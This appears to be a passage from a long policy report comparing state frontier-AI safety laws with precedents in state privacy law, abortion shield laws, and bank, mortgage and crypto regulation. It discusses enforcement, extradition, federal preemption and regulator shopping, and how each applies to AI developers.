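Many identity theft victims never complain, and a breach notice may prompt some to do so, which would hide part of the law's benefit. Companies that notified customers in every state after the ChoicePoint case would also have reduced the difference between states. Both problems suggest that the true effect could be larger than 6.1 percent. But most identity theft doesn't begin with a breach, so the effect on all identity theft would be smaller.

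### What the patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of separate state privacy laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants a single federal law. In 2022 it estimated that if all 50 states passed their own laws, out-of-state businesses would bear costs of $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would bear about $200 billion of the ten-year total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeats both totals without mentioning the ten-year period, so readers could mistake them for yearly costs, which are about a tenth as large.

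The estimate has larger problems. Only 24 states, not all 50, have passed laws, and most chose a lighter model than California's. Companies would also still bear some of the cost under a strict federal law, because they would have to find, protect and delete people's data. An estimate of the patchwork's cost should count only the extra cost caused by differences between state laws.

That extra cost depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 to comply with its first privacy law and $5,000 to adapt to each later one. Complying with 24 laws would cost $215,000, compared with $2.4 million if it had to start afresh for each. Lawyers' advice suggests that reuse is common. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* tells clients that the state's act requires little new work from a business with a mature programme.

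Complying with the first state privacy law can still be expensive. Economists advising California's justice department estimated that initial compliance with the state's 2018 act would cost up to $55 billion, though much of that figure depended on how many small firms the act would cover. A single provision can also cost a company more than an entire law copied from another state. New Jersey's rules for data brokers, for example, include registration fees of up to $1.5 million.

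### Enforcing the laws together

Almost no state lets individuals sue under its privacy law, so enforcement depends on a few public offices. In April 2025, regulators from seven states, including California, Colorado and Republican-led Indiana, formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined that October. In *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement*, Mack describes a "historic shift" towards such cooperation.

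Its first public project was in September 2025, when California, Colorado and Connecticut wrote to companies that seemed to be ignoring the browser signals. Each state could use its own law because the three laws have similar requirements. That November, California, Connecticut and New York reached a joint $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach of students' data.

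States can also cooperate under older laws. In 2022, forty attorneys general used general consumer protection law to reach a $391.5 million settlement with Google over its tracking of users' locations. California's largest settlements under its privacy act have been far smaller. Its privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in 2025, partly for failing to honour opt-outs. Penalties of this size may not deter a company that earns more from the data.

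### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier AI laws spread much as state privacy laws did, except that later states copied California. In privacy, most states passed over California's law in favor of the industry's lighter template, which came from the second state to legislate. For frontier AI, California itself adopted the lighter template after the veto of SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed. The close similarity of the laws in both fields weakens the argument that each one adds a heavy compliance burden.

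Like state privacy laws, the frontier laws also rely on state enforcers, and the opt-out studies are a warning, because they found companies failing to honour a simple right that anyone could test with a browser. It is much harder to check from outside whether a frontier developer restricts access to model weights or monitors its agents as promised, so Illinois's audits are more useful than similar audits would be in privacy. Enforcement should be easier in another respect, because the frontier laws, like Florida's privacy law, put their main duties on a few very large companies. One office could read every safety framework, and several states could share the work.

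Cost estimates for state privacy laws are a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws because they cover businesses of every kind, including small ones that hold customer data but sell nothing related to it. The frontier laws exempt such companies.

Privacy violations also have identifiable victims, who can complain to a regulator, join a lawsuit or notice a theft from their account. Identity theft is common enough for researchers to measure whether a law reduced it. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not happened, and a safeguard that a developer neglects may cause no harm for years and then affect many people at once. Breach notification worked partly by warning the people at risk, but SB 53's incident reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential, so the public cannot respond to them and pressure on the developer has to come from the state.

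## Abortion laws that differ across state lines

State privacy laws differ mainly in strictness, and a company can usually obey all of them at once. Abortion laws conflict more directly, because some states punish what others protect as medical care. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (June 2022), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, which left the matter to legislators. At the end of 2025, thirteen states had total bans with limited exceptions, and six others banned abortion starting at six or twelve weeks of pregnancy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Fewer patients traveled for abortions in 2025 as telehealth care increased*.

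Many patients end a pregnancy at home with two drugs, mifepristone and misoprostol. A doctor in New York can prescribe them after an online consultation and post them to Texas. Texas then has difficulty enforcing its ban, because the doctor may have no office, licence or property there. A state would have the same difficulty with an AI developer that served its residents from elsewhere and had no offices or assets in the state.

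### Abortions, travel and telehealth since the bans

The number of abortions nationwide has risen since the bans. The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 1,126,760, with the monthly average rising from 85,780 in 2023 to 93,900 in 2025. The last full census before *Dobbs* found about 930,000 abortions in 2020, though it used a different method. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, reached almost the same 2025 total as #WeCount in Steupert's *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025* (2026).

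Telehealth abortions, in which a clinician consults remotely and mails the pills, grew from 5 percent of all abortions in April 2022 to 29 percent in December 2025. That month, providers relying on shield laws sent pills to 14,870 patients in states that ban abortion or restrict telehealth abortion. Those patients accounted for 54 percent of telehealth abortions and about 16 percent of all abortions.

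*Full-Year Estimates Show Overall Stability in Abortion Incidence* (Maddow-Zimet and Forouzan, 2026) gives separate estimates from the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights. These were the institute's first full-year figures to include pills mailed to residents of states with total bans. The table combines numbers from the institute's *Guttmacher Releases Full-Year 2025 Abortion Incidence and Travel Data* with travel figures that Fierce Healthcare reported.

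| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions provided by clinicians, nationwide | 1,124,000 | 1,126,000 |
| People who crossed a state line for an abortion | 154,000 | 142,000 |
| Those travellers who came from total-ban states | 74,000 | 62,000 |
| Telehealth abortions in total-ban states | 74,000 | 91,000 |

About 148,000 residents of total-ban states received abortion care through travel or telehealth in 2024, and about 153,000 did in 2025, so mailed pills seem to have replaced travel more than they added to the total. The change was largest in Texas, where the closest clinics in New Mexico are hundreds of miles from most of the population. The Guttmacher Institute found that the number of Texans travelling for an abortion fell by more than 10,000 between 2023 and 2025, and that travel fell as telehealth rose in every Southern state with a total ban.

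These figures have limits. #WeCount asks all known providers for monthly counts and estimates the missing ones, which made up 22 percent of its total in 2025, twice the earlier share. It counts pills when a provider sends them, so it includes some that patients never took. It leaves out abortions without a clinician, such as those using pills from foreign websites. It also doesn't measure how many people in ban states wanted an abortion and did not get one, so a higher national total doesn't mean that the bans had no effect. Telehealth also grew in states where abortion is legal.

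### What a shield law does

*Abortion Trends Before and After Dobbs*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 23 states with shield laws for clinicians who treat patients from states that ban or restrict abortion. Some of these laws, including New York's, also protect a clinician whose patient stays in the other state.

A shield law can't stop Texas from suing a doctor or charging her with a crime. It withholds the help that Texas would need from officials in the doctor's own state. New York's protections work at three points:

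- Extradition: if another state charges a New York doctor with a crime for providing an abortion, the governor may not hand her over unless she was in that state at the time and then fled.
- Judgments: if a court elsewhere orders her to pay, public employees in New York may not use government resources to help collect the money.
- Investigations: police and other officials may not help the other state gather evidence against her.

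New York also lets a doctor sue those who brought a case against her elsewhere, to recover what it cost her.

### The Louisiana indictment

Two states have tested these protections against the same doctor, Margaret Carpenter, who practises in Ulster County, New York. In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted her. Prosecutors allege that she prescribed abortion pills online to a woman who gave them to her teenage daughter. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, requested her extradition, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused in February.

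The Constitution's Extradition Clause requires a state to return a person charged with a crime "who shall flee from Justice". Since *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987), federal courts have been able to order an unwilling governor to comply. But Carpenter was not in Louisiana when she wrote the prescription, and the Supreme Court held in *Hyatt v. Corkran* (1903) that a person who was outside the state at the time of the crime has not fled that state. Most states have a uniform law that lets a governor surrender such a person anyway. New York's shield law bars its governor from doing so when the charge concerns protected care.

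Louisiana therefore has a weak claim to compel New York to extradite Carpenter. Truthout, a left-leaning news site, similarly describes extradition as mostly a matter for governors, and it calls the Texas judgment the first significant legal test of the shield law. The indictment still restricts her travel, because the governor of a state without a shield law may be willing to send her to Louisiana.

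### The Texas judgment

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton brought a civil suit against Carpenter for practising medicine without a Texas licence and prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. Carpenter did not respond, so on February 13, 2025, the same day Hochul refused the Louisiana request, a Texas court entered a default judgment. It ordered her to pay $100,000 and stop prescribing the pills to Texans.

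Texas can't seize a house or bank account in New York with a Texas order alone. Alicia Bannon of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, explains that a creditor first has to "domesticate" the judgment through New York's courts. Texas filed its papers in Ulster County in March, and the acting county clerk, Taylor Bruck, rejected them, citing the shield law. He rejected them again in July, and Texas sued him.

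Justice David Gandin dismissed the suit on October 31, 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*, he held that the shield law covers all local government employees and all uses of government resources, even though the law doesn't mention county clerks. He didn't decide whether the shield law is constitutional, because he found that the proceeding did not raise the question.

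That question depends on the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires each state to respect the "public Acts, Records, and judicial Proceedings" of the others. The duty is weak for statutes, since a state can usually apply its own law to events within its borders, but strong for judgments. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court required Mississippi to enforce a Missouri judgment based on a gambling contract that was a crime in Mississippi. So New York can't refuse to enforce a valid Texas judgment merely because it objects to Texas's policy.

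New York has two better arguments. The first is that a state doesn't have to enforce another state's penal judgments, which punish an offence against the public instead of compensating a victim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the $100,000 as damages, but the Network for Public Health Law calls it a civil penalty, which seems more accurate because the money would go to the state of Texas, not the patient. The second is that a default judgment binds Carpenter only if the Texas court had jurisdiction over her. She could still contest that in New York, but a state's courts often have jurisdiction over a person who deliberately posts a product to a customer there.

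Texas appealed in November 2025. New York's attorney general, whom Gandin had refused to let into the case, filed her own appeal in December. Both appeals were pending in April 2026, and a change of attorney general in Texas may end them before a court rules. On November 20, 2026, Paxton dropped similar suits against two other doctors and against Debra Lynch, a nurse practitioner in Delaware. He leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, has called challenges to other states' shield laws "judicially absurd" (The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026)). Johnson could drop the Carpenter appeal too, although the Texas judgment would still stand.

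### Suits by private citizens

Texas House Bill 7, which took effect in December 2025, also lets private citizens sue people who make, distribute or mail abortion pills to or from the state, for at least $100,000 per violation. A plaintiff who is not a close relative keeps a tenth of the award, and the rest goes to charity. The woman who takes the pills is not liable.

A Galveston County man is using the law to sue Remy Coeytaux, a California doctor he accuses of supplying the pills that the man's girlfriend took. Paxton had also sued Coeytaux, but his withdrawal of that suit doesn't affect the private one.

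Private suits may also avoid the penal exception, because a judgment that compensates a man for his own loss looks much less like a punishment than one that pays a state treasury. But a fixed minimum of $100,000, available even to people who lost nothing, looks partly like a penalty, and a court outside Texas could treat it as one.

Other legislatures are likely to copy the approach. *2026 Repro Wrap Up* (Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 950 state bills on abortion, contraception and paid leave that year for the advocacy group Reproductive Freedom for All. It describes new restrictions that are meant to apply beyond a state's borders and that spread quickly as "copycat bills", much as California's frontier AI text spread to New York and Illinois.

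### The federal rule on mifepristone

States that cannot stop abortion pills at their borders are challenging the federal rule that lets pharmacies and doctors mail them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone in 2000 and for years required patients to collect it in person. The agency stopped enforcing that requirement in 2021 and removed it in 2023. Louisiana wants a federal court to restore it, which would end telehealth prescribing of the drug nationwide, according to the Associated Press' *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026).

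The dispute reached the Supreme Court in May 2026, according to KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026), and then continued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas. In July the FDA joined the drug's makers in opposing the state. They said restoring the requirement would "threaten chaos" and disrupt the agency's own review of the drug (Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*).

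At the argument on September 9, the judges pressed Louisiana on whether the federal rule harms the state in a way that gives it standing to sue (Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*). In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an earlier challenge to mifepristone for lack of standing, ruling that the anti-abortion doctors who brought it had not been harmed. No ruling in Louisiana's case has been reported since the argument.

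If Louisiana won, no shield law could help, because New York can't authorise what federal law forbids. The order would also affect patients in states that allow telehealth abortion, who received more than 12,000 of the telehealth prescriptions in December 2025. It would not end telehealth abortion completely, since doctors could still prescribe misoprostol alone.

A permissive federal rule doesn't have the same power over strict states. GenBioPro, which makes the abortion drug mifepristone, argued that the FDA's rules on the drug preempt West Virginia's abortion ban, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2025. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, states can restrict mifepristone more tightly than the FDA does.

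### Could a state shelter an AI developer?

An AI service crosses state lines even more easily than a parcel of pills. But New York's shield law protects Carpenter because her home, practice and savings are in New York, and large AI developers are not in that position. California doesn't need another state's help to question OpenAI's San Francisco staff or collect a fine from the company. It could also reach the hypothetical Texas company that earns $110 million a year from Californians, by going after money that California customers owe the company.

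A Texas developer with no assets in California might escape California's fines even without a shield law. SB 53's penalties go to the state, so California would have to ask a Texas court to collect them, and that court could invoke the same penal exception that New York relies on against Texas. A Californian who won damages from the developer for an injury would have a much better claim to enforcement in Texas.

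No state appears to have passed a law that shields AI developers from other states' AI laws. The closest statutes are "right to compute" laws. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the first, Montana's Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. It requires government restrictions on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

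| | New York's abortion shield law | Montana's Right to Compute Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | New York officials who might help another state | Montana's own state and local governments |
| Another state's fine or judgment | Officials may not help collect it | No provision |
| Another state's investigation | Officials may not assist | No provision |
| Protection for someone who serves customers elsewhere | Yes, for protected health care | None against the customers' state |

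A company in Montana that offered a frontier model to Californians would have the same duties under SB 53 as one in Nevada. The act also offers only weak protection within Montana, because a later legislature could override it with a strict AI law. Utah and Texas have "sandbox" programmes that relax some rules for companies testing AI products, but these too affect only the state's own rules.

A true shield law for AI could still weaken oversight somewhat by blocking investigations. California can punish a company that withholds documents in a lawsuit, but it needs another state's courts to compel testimony from a former engineer who lives there. If Texas barred its courts from enforcing such subpoenas, a developer with its safety staff in Austin would be harder to investigate. That obstacle could matter more than protection from fines in a case like Attorney General Bonta's suit against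 OpenAI, which depends on what employees knew before the attack.

The nearest equivalent to Carpenter in AI would be a small group or foreign company that published a model's weights from a place whose officials refused to cooperate. Carpenter knows her patients' addresses and could decline to mail pills to Texas. A publisher of weights can block visitors in a particular state from its own site, but anyone with a copy can pass it on.

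The Texas withdrawals also show a weakness in laws that only public officials can enforce. One election ended several of the state's suits, while the Galveston man's case continues. The frontier AI laws have the same weakness, so a new attorney general could stop enforcing developers' safety promises without any change in the law.

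## Banks, lenders and crypto firms choosing their regulator

A shield law protects a doctor in her home state but not from courts elsewhere. Banks have had stronger protection since 1978, when the Supreme Court held that a bank may charge customers in every state the interest rate its home state allows. Banks can also choose their supervisor by choosing a charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters national banks, and states charter state banks. Lenders have used both the choice of home state and the choice of charter, and economists have measured some of the results.

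### How Nebraska's interest rate reached Minnesota

In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha signed up credit card customers in Minnesota. Nebraska let it charge 18 percent a year on balances under $1,000, while Minnesota's limit was 12 percent. Minnesota banks could charge an annual fee to make up the difference, and Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis charged $10. A customer who owed $900 all year would have paid Marquette $118 and the Omaha bank $162, while a customer who paid off the card every month would have paid Marquette $10 and the Omaha bank nothing. Marquette sued, saying it was losing customers.

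The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge the interest rate allowed by the state "where the bank is located". In *Marquette v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a bank is located in the state named in its charter papers, wherever its cardholders live or shop. The justices reasoned that a bank could never be sure which state's limit applied if its location changed with each purchase. They accepted that the ruling might weaken state usury laws, which cap interest rates, but said that only Congress could change the result.

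Lawyers call this interest rate exportation. In 1980 Congress gave state-chartered banks the same power, although it let states opt out.

South Dakota removed its interest rate caps in February 1980, and a month later it invited out-of-state bank companies to open card subsidiaries. Citicorp moved its national card business there from New York. In 1981 Delaware also removed its caps, set tax rates that fell as a bank's income rose, and required each new bank to employ at least 100 people in the state within a year. Both states at first limited the new banks to one office that was unlikely to attract local customers, which protected their own banks from competition.

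The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) found that card lending by American commercial banks grew by $72.4 billion from 1980 to 1987, and that Delaware and South Dakota took just over half of that growth. Bank employment rose 347 percent in Delaware and 75 percent in South Dakota, compared with 7 percent nationally. Delaware's income tax receipts from banks rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million. An aide to South Dakota's governor later ranked Citibank's arrival with the Homestead Act and Mount Rushmore, according to South Dakota News Watch.

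Other states had to respond. Illinois dropped its card rate cap in 1981, and Iowa did so in 1984 after a major bank indicated it might move its card business. Michigan kept a limit of 1.5 percent a month, and several of its largest banking companies set up subsidiaries in other states. Michigan's cap still applied to its own lenders but no longer protected residents who got a card from a Delaware bank.

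Relocation worked for Citicorp because federal law tied the interest rate it could charge to the bank's location. No federal statute similarly ties the rules for AI developers to their location, so leaving California doesn't free them from the state's SB 53.

### The federal override of 2004

Congress did little about predatory mortgage lending from the mid-1990s on, so states and cities passed their own laws. The state laws restricted terms such as prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early), and some required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) describes how lenders who feared liability then organised an attack on the state and city laws.

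Federal regulators gave the lenders relief without a new statute. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, had exempted federal thrifts from most state lending laws in 1996. In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not bind National City Bank or its subprime lending subsidiary. It then extended the exemption to all national banks and their operating subsidiaries, effective February 2004.

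The OCC's new rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), preempted state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's exercise of its federal powers. General state laws on contracts, crimes, zoning and injuries mostly still applied. In place of the state lending rules, the OCC barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on the foreclosure value of the borrower's property and from engaging in unfair or deceptive practices.

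Banks supported the rule by arguing, as AI companies do now, that differing state laws forced them to design separate products for each state or leave some markets. State attorneys general, legislators and banking regulators replied that the OCC had no authority to issue it. Two years later, Congress's audit office (GAO 2006) recommended that the OCC clarify which state consumer laws the rules displaced, and the OCC agreed.

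### What happened to the mortgages

The override gave economists a useful comparison because it freed national banks from strict state laws, while independent mortgage companies in the same states still had to obey them. In states without strict laws, the override changed little for either group.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages made from 2002 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Most of these loans went to people with weaker credit or incomplete paperwork. The study counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and it controlled for credit scores, house prices and unemployment.

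Their clearest result concerns fixed-rate loans that refinanced an existing mortgage. Before the override, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were about 35 percent lower in states with strict laws than in states without them. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower, so the odds ratio rose from 0.65 to 0.86, or by about 32 percent. Part of that rise reflected a worsening market, which they measured by the rise of about 10 percent in the independent companies' ratio. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so they attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to the override.

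They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on loans to buy homes, which many state laws covered less strictly. The sample also leaves out loans repaid or foreclosed on before December 2006. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again found higher default risk but called the results most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. This difference between the versions is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

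*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examined loan terms. It compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that local changes in demand would affect both groups. After the override, national banks were about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where about 30 percent of loans had one. Their borrowers' credit scores were 40 points lower on average.

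The team also found that the override changed lending by companies it did not cover. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors offered more loans with risky features that state law had not banned, such as interest-only payments. Those competitors' loans were 3.5 percent more likely to default. The final article, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), also reports this competition effect and adds that the competitors attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

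If the same thing happened in AI, competition from a developer exempt from state safety rules could push developers still subject to them to cut safeguards the law did not require. This is plausible because frontier developers compete on release dates, but nobody has measured it.

### How much the override contributed to the crisis

John Dugan, who headed the OCC, answered the critics in April 2010 before the commission investigating the financial crisis. He testified that national banks and their subsidiaries made only 10 percent of subprime mortgages from 2005 to 2007, and that lenders subject to state law made 72 percent of all nonprime loans (Dugan, 2010, *Statement of John C. Dugan*). He argued that the worst loans came from companies that only the states regulated. The commission's chair, Phil Angelides, told the regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your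 hands," according to the student news service Medill (2010).

Dugan's figures are strong evidence that the override was not the main cause of the crisis. They also show how weak many state regimes were. About 20 states had strict lending laws by the researchers' definition, and a lender "subject to state law" elsewhere might have faced hardly any rules. But his figures leave out the override's effect on competitors and the loans of federal thrifts, which the OTS had exempted, so they don't show that the override was harmless. According to Ding and colleagues, exempt lenders made 16 percent of high-cost loans in states with strict laws in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. Part of that increase probably came from the collapse of independent lenders in 2007.

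Di Maggio and Kermani (2016) estimate in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* that the override also raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006 and annual house price growth by 3.3 percent, with a sharp decline afterwards. The override reduced missed payments during the boom and increased them in the bust, so a regulator judging the policy by its results in 2005 would have thought it a success.

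Dugan, who defended the override, told the commission that the federal government should set minimum underwriting standards for every mortgage lender, and that such rules would have made the crisis much less severe.

### State examiners were more lenient

Evidence from bank examinations suggests that state regulators are more lenient than federal ones, contrary to what the mortgage studies suggest. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same state-chartered banks. The examiners take turns on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient one.

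Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. The researchers attributed the gap partly to how much weight state examiners gave the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

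The two sets of findings are consistent if state legislators wrote strict rules for lenders while state examiners were reluctant to punish local banks. California could face the same conflict with OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ thousands of people there and pay taxes to the state. Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that the state will act after a public scandal. It is less evidence of how firmly an official would object to a weak safety test that nobody else knew about.

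### Countrywide, AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

The OTS was the smallest federal banking regulator and was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. It had a reason to be accommodating because it would lose income if a large institution left for another regulator.

Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, decided in November 2006 to give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that some people considered the OTS more tolerant, while the company said it wanted a single principal regulator. The OTS approved the change in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007). By then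 the subprime market was already collapsing, and Countrywide had made most of its bad loans under other regulators, so the switch cannot explain them.

In December 1999 the OTS granted the insurer AIG a charter for a savings bank (OTS, 1999), and owning that bank made the OTS the supervisor of the whole group. New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, said AIG had in effect selected its regulator this way (Insurance Journal, 2009). Even in 2010 the savings bank held $1.1 billion in assets, a tiny part of the company.

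AIG nearly failed in September 2008 because another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In its defence, OTS (2010) pointed out that this subsidiary was operating long before the agency became AIG's supervisor. Dinallo testified that federal legislation had exempted the swaps from regulation, which also partly supports the agency's defence. A stricter supervisor could still have questioned the risk to the group as a whole.

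IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two more thrifts under the OTS, failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The evidence that lax supervision by the OTS attracted bad firms is weaker than the agency's reputation suggests. In *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), David Zaring describes a study he did with Dain Donelson comparing the 2008 share returns of thrifts and banks. Thrifts did only marginally worse, if at all. Firms that had switched between the two charters did not differ significantly either, though there were few of them. One year's share returns measure supervision only indirectly, and Zaring does not call the evidence definitive.

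Research cited by Di Maggio and colleagues also found that most banks that changed regulators between 1970 and 2012 were small, and that in later years banks usually changed because of a merger. Two large banks, JPMorgan and HSBC, moved from state to national charters in 2004, the year of the override.

### What Dodd-Frank and *Cantero* changed

Besides removing one regulator, Dodd-Frank required all mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, while letting states set stricter rules than the bureau's. It also ended the exemption from state law for national banks' operating subsidiaries.

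For national banks themselves, Dodd-Frank restored a narrower test from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). A state consumer finance law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, if another federal law displaces it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers. The OCC must decide case by case and cannot declare the whole field preempted. The agency still took a broad view of preemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*. Dodd-Frank did not change interest rate exportation, so a national bank in Delaware can still charge Michigan borrowers the rates Delaware allows.

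In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. An appeals court had found the law preempted because it controlled how a bank used its powers, regardless of how much it cost the bank. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. It told courts to assess how much a state law interferes with a bank's powers in practice by comparing it with the laws in earlier cases. National banks can therefore no longer assume that a state law is preempted merely because it affects lending, but they can't be certain which laws will survive.

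If an AI statute displaced state laws that "significantly interfere" with developing models, lawyers would have to argue over each state law in the same way. An audit requirement might survive that test, while a ban on releasing a model probably would not.

### New York's licence for crypto firms

Crypto companies had no national charter to choose when New York began licensing them in 2015. The state's Department of Financial Services required a licence, known as the BitLicense, from businesses that stored, exchanged or issued virtual currency for New Yorkers. Licensees had to hold capital, keep detailed records, run security and anti-money-laundering programmes, and get approval for new products. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost of applying at about $100,000.

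At least ten companies stopped serving New York that summer, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex and the currency-swapping service ShapeShift. Larger or better-funded companies mostly stayed. Circle received the first licence in September 2015, Coinbase got one in January 2017, and newcomers such as the trading app Robinhood, licensed in 2019, followed. The market grew mainly through companies like these, and those that had left generally did not return. Kraken still did not serve New Yorkers ten years later.

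Kraken looked for a friendlier regulator, and in 2020 it obtained a new kind of bank charter that Wyoming had designed for crypto companies. The charter let Kraken operate under Wyoming's supervision but did not exempt it from needing New York's licence, because a state's permission for crypto applies only within that state. Banks, by contrast, can charge customers in other states the interest rates their home state allows.

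Other states were slow to copy New York. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 2020. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2022, but the state enacted a licensing law the next year that let some firms already approved by New York get a conditional licence. Illinois followed in 2025. California, New York and Illinois now have both crypto licensing and frontier AI laws. They took ten years to converge on crypto and nine months on AI. AI was faster partly because SB 53 requires documents from companies, while licensing requires a state to employ people to examine companies and approve products.

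Some crypto firms have since sought the federal permission that was missing in 2015. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved national trust bank charters for five of them, including Circle and Paxos. New York had supervised Paxos for a decade. A national charter would free the chartered business from state licensing.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, divides supervision of payment stablecoins in another way. These are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. The act takes full effect by January 2027.

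An issuer with no more than $10 billion of tokens outstanding can choose state supervision, but only if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury sets the principles for judging similarity, and a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reviews the states' certifications. An issuer that outgrows the limit must come under the federal framework or stop issuing new tokens, unless it gets a waiver.

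The act also lets issuers operate in other states under their home state's supervision. Other states can apply their laws to an out-of-state issuer only as far as they could to a federally licensed one, and the home state's law applies where theirs cannot. General consumer protection law still applies. If Wyoming's regime qualified, a small issuer supervised there could serve New Yorkers without New York's approval, which Kraken could not do with its Wyoming charter.

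The minimum standard and the size limit make this much safer than the credit card rule, which let South Dakota abolish its interest rate limit. But "substantially similar" describes written rules, and the examiner study found large differences in how officials applied the same rating system to the same banks. A state could copy every federal rule but employ few examiners, and so attract issuers from stricter states.

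### Federal designs that would let AI developers choose

Companies gained most from choosing their regulator when its permission was valid everywhere. No state AI law now offers such permission. OpenAI asked for something similar in 2025, when it urged California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks. Congress could create permission valid nationwide in at least three ways.

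| Design | Precedent | What an AI version might say | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state rule | Credit card interest | A developer that obeys its home state's law may offer its models everywhere | One state attracts developers by abolishing its rules |
| Optional federal licence | National bank and thrift charters | A federal licence replaces state frontier laws for developers that choose it | Regulators compete for companies, especially if fees fund them |
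| Certified state supervision | GENIUS Act | Smaller developers may use any state whose rules match a federal standard | States with the same rules enforce them unequally |

The June 2026 draft in Congress uses none of these, since it would suspend state development rules and put one federal agency in charge. Developers could no longer shop between governments, but they could still choose among licensed private auditors and would pay them, much as thrifts paid the OTS. Congress could reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by having the agency assign them. It could also keep state rules in force beside the audits, so that a lenient auditor would not be the only check.

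Under a home-state rule, which state regulates a developer would depend mostly on how the rule defines home. If a corporate charter were enough, a developer could change its regulator by filing papers to move its charter, as Tesla moved its own to Texas. A definition based on where staff build the models would be much harder to exploit. It would also let California set the rules for OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the country, which supporters of federal preemption are trying to prevent.
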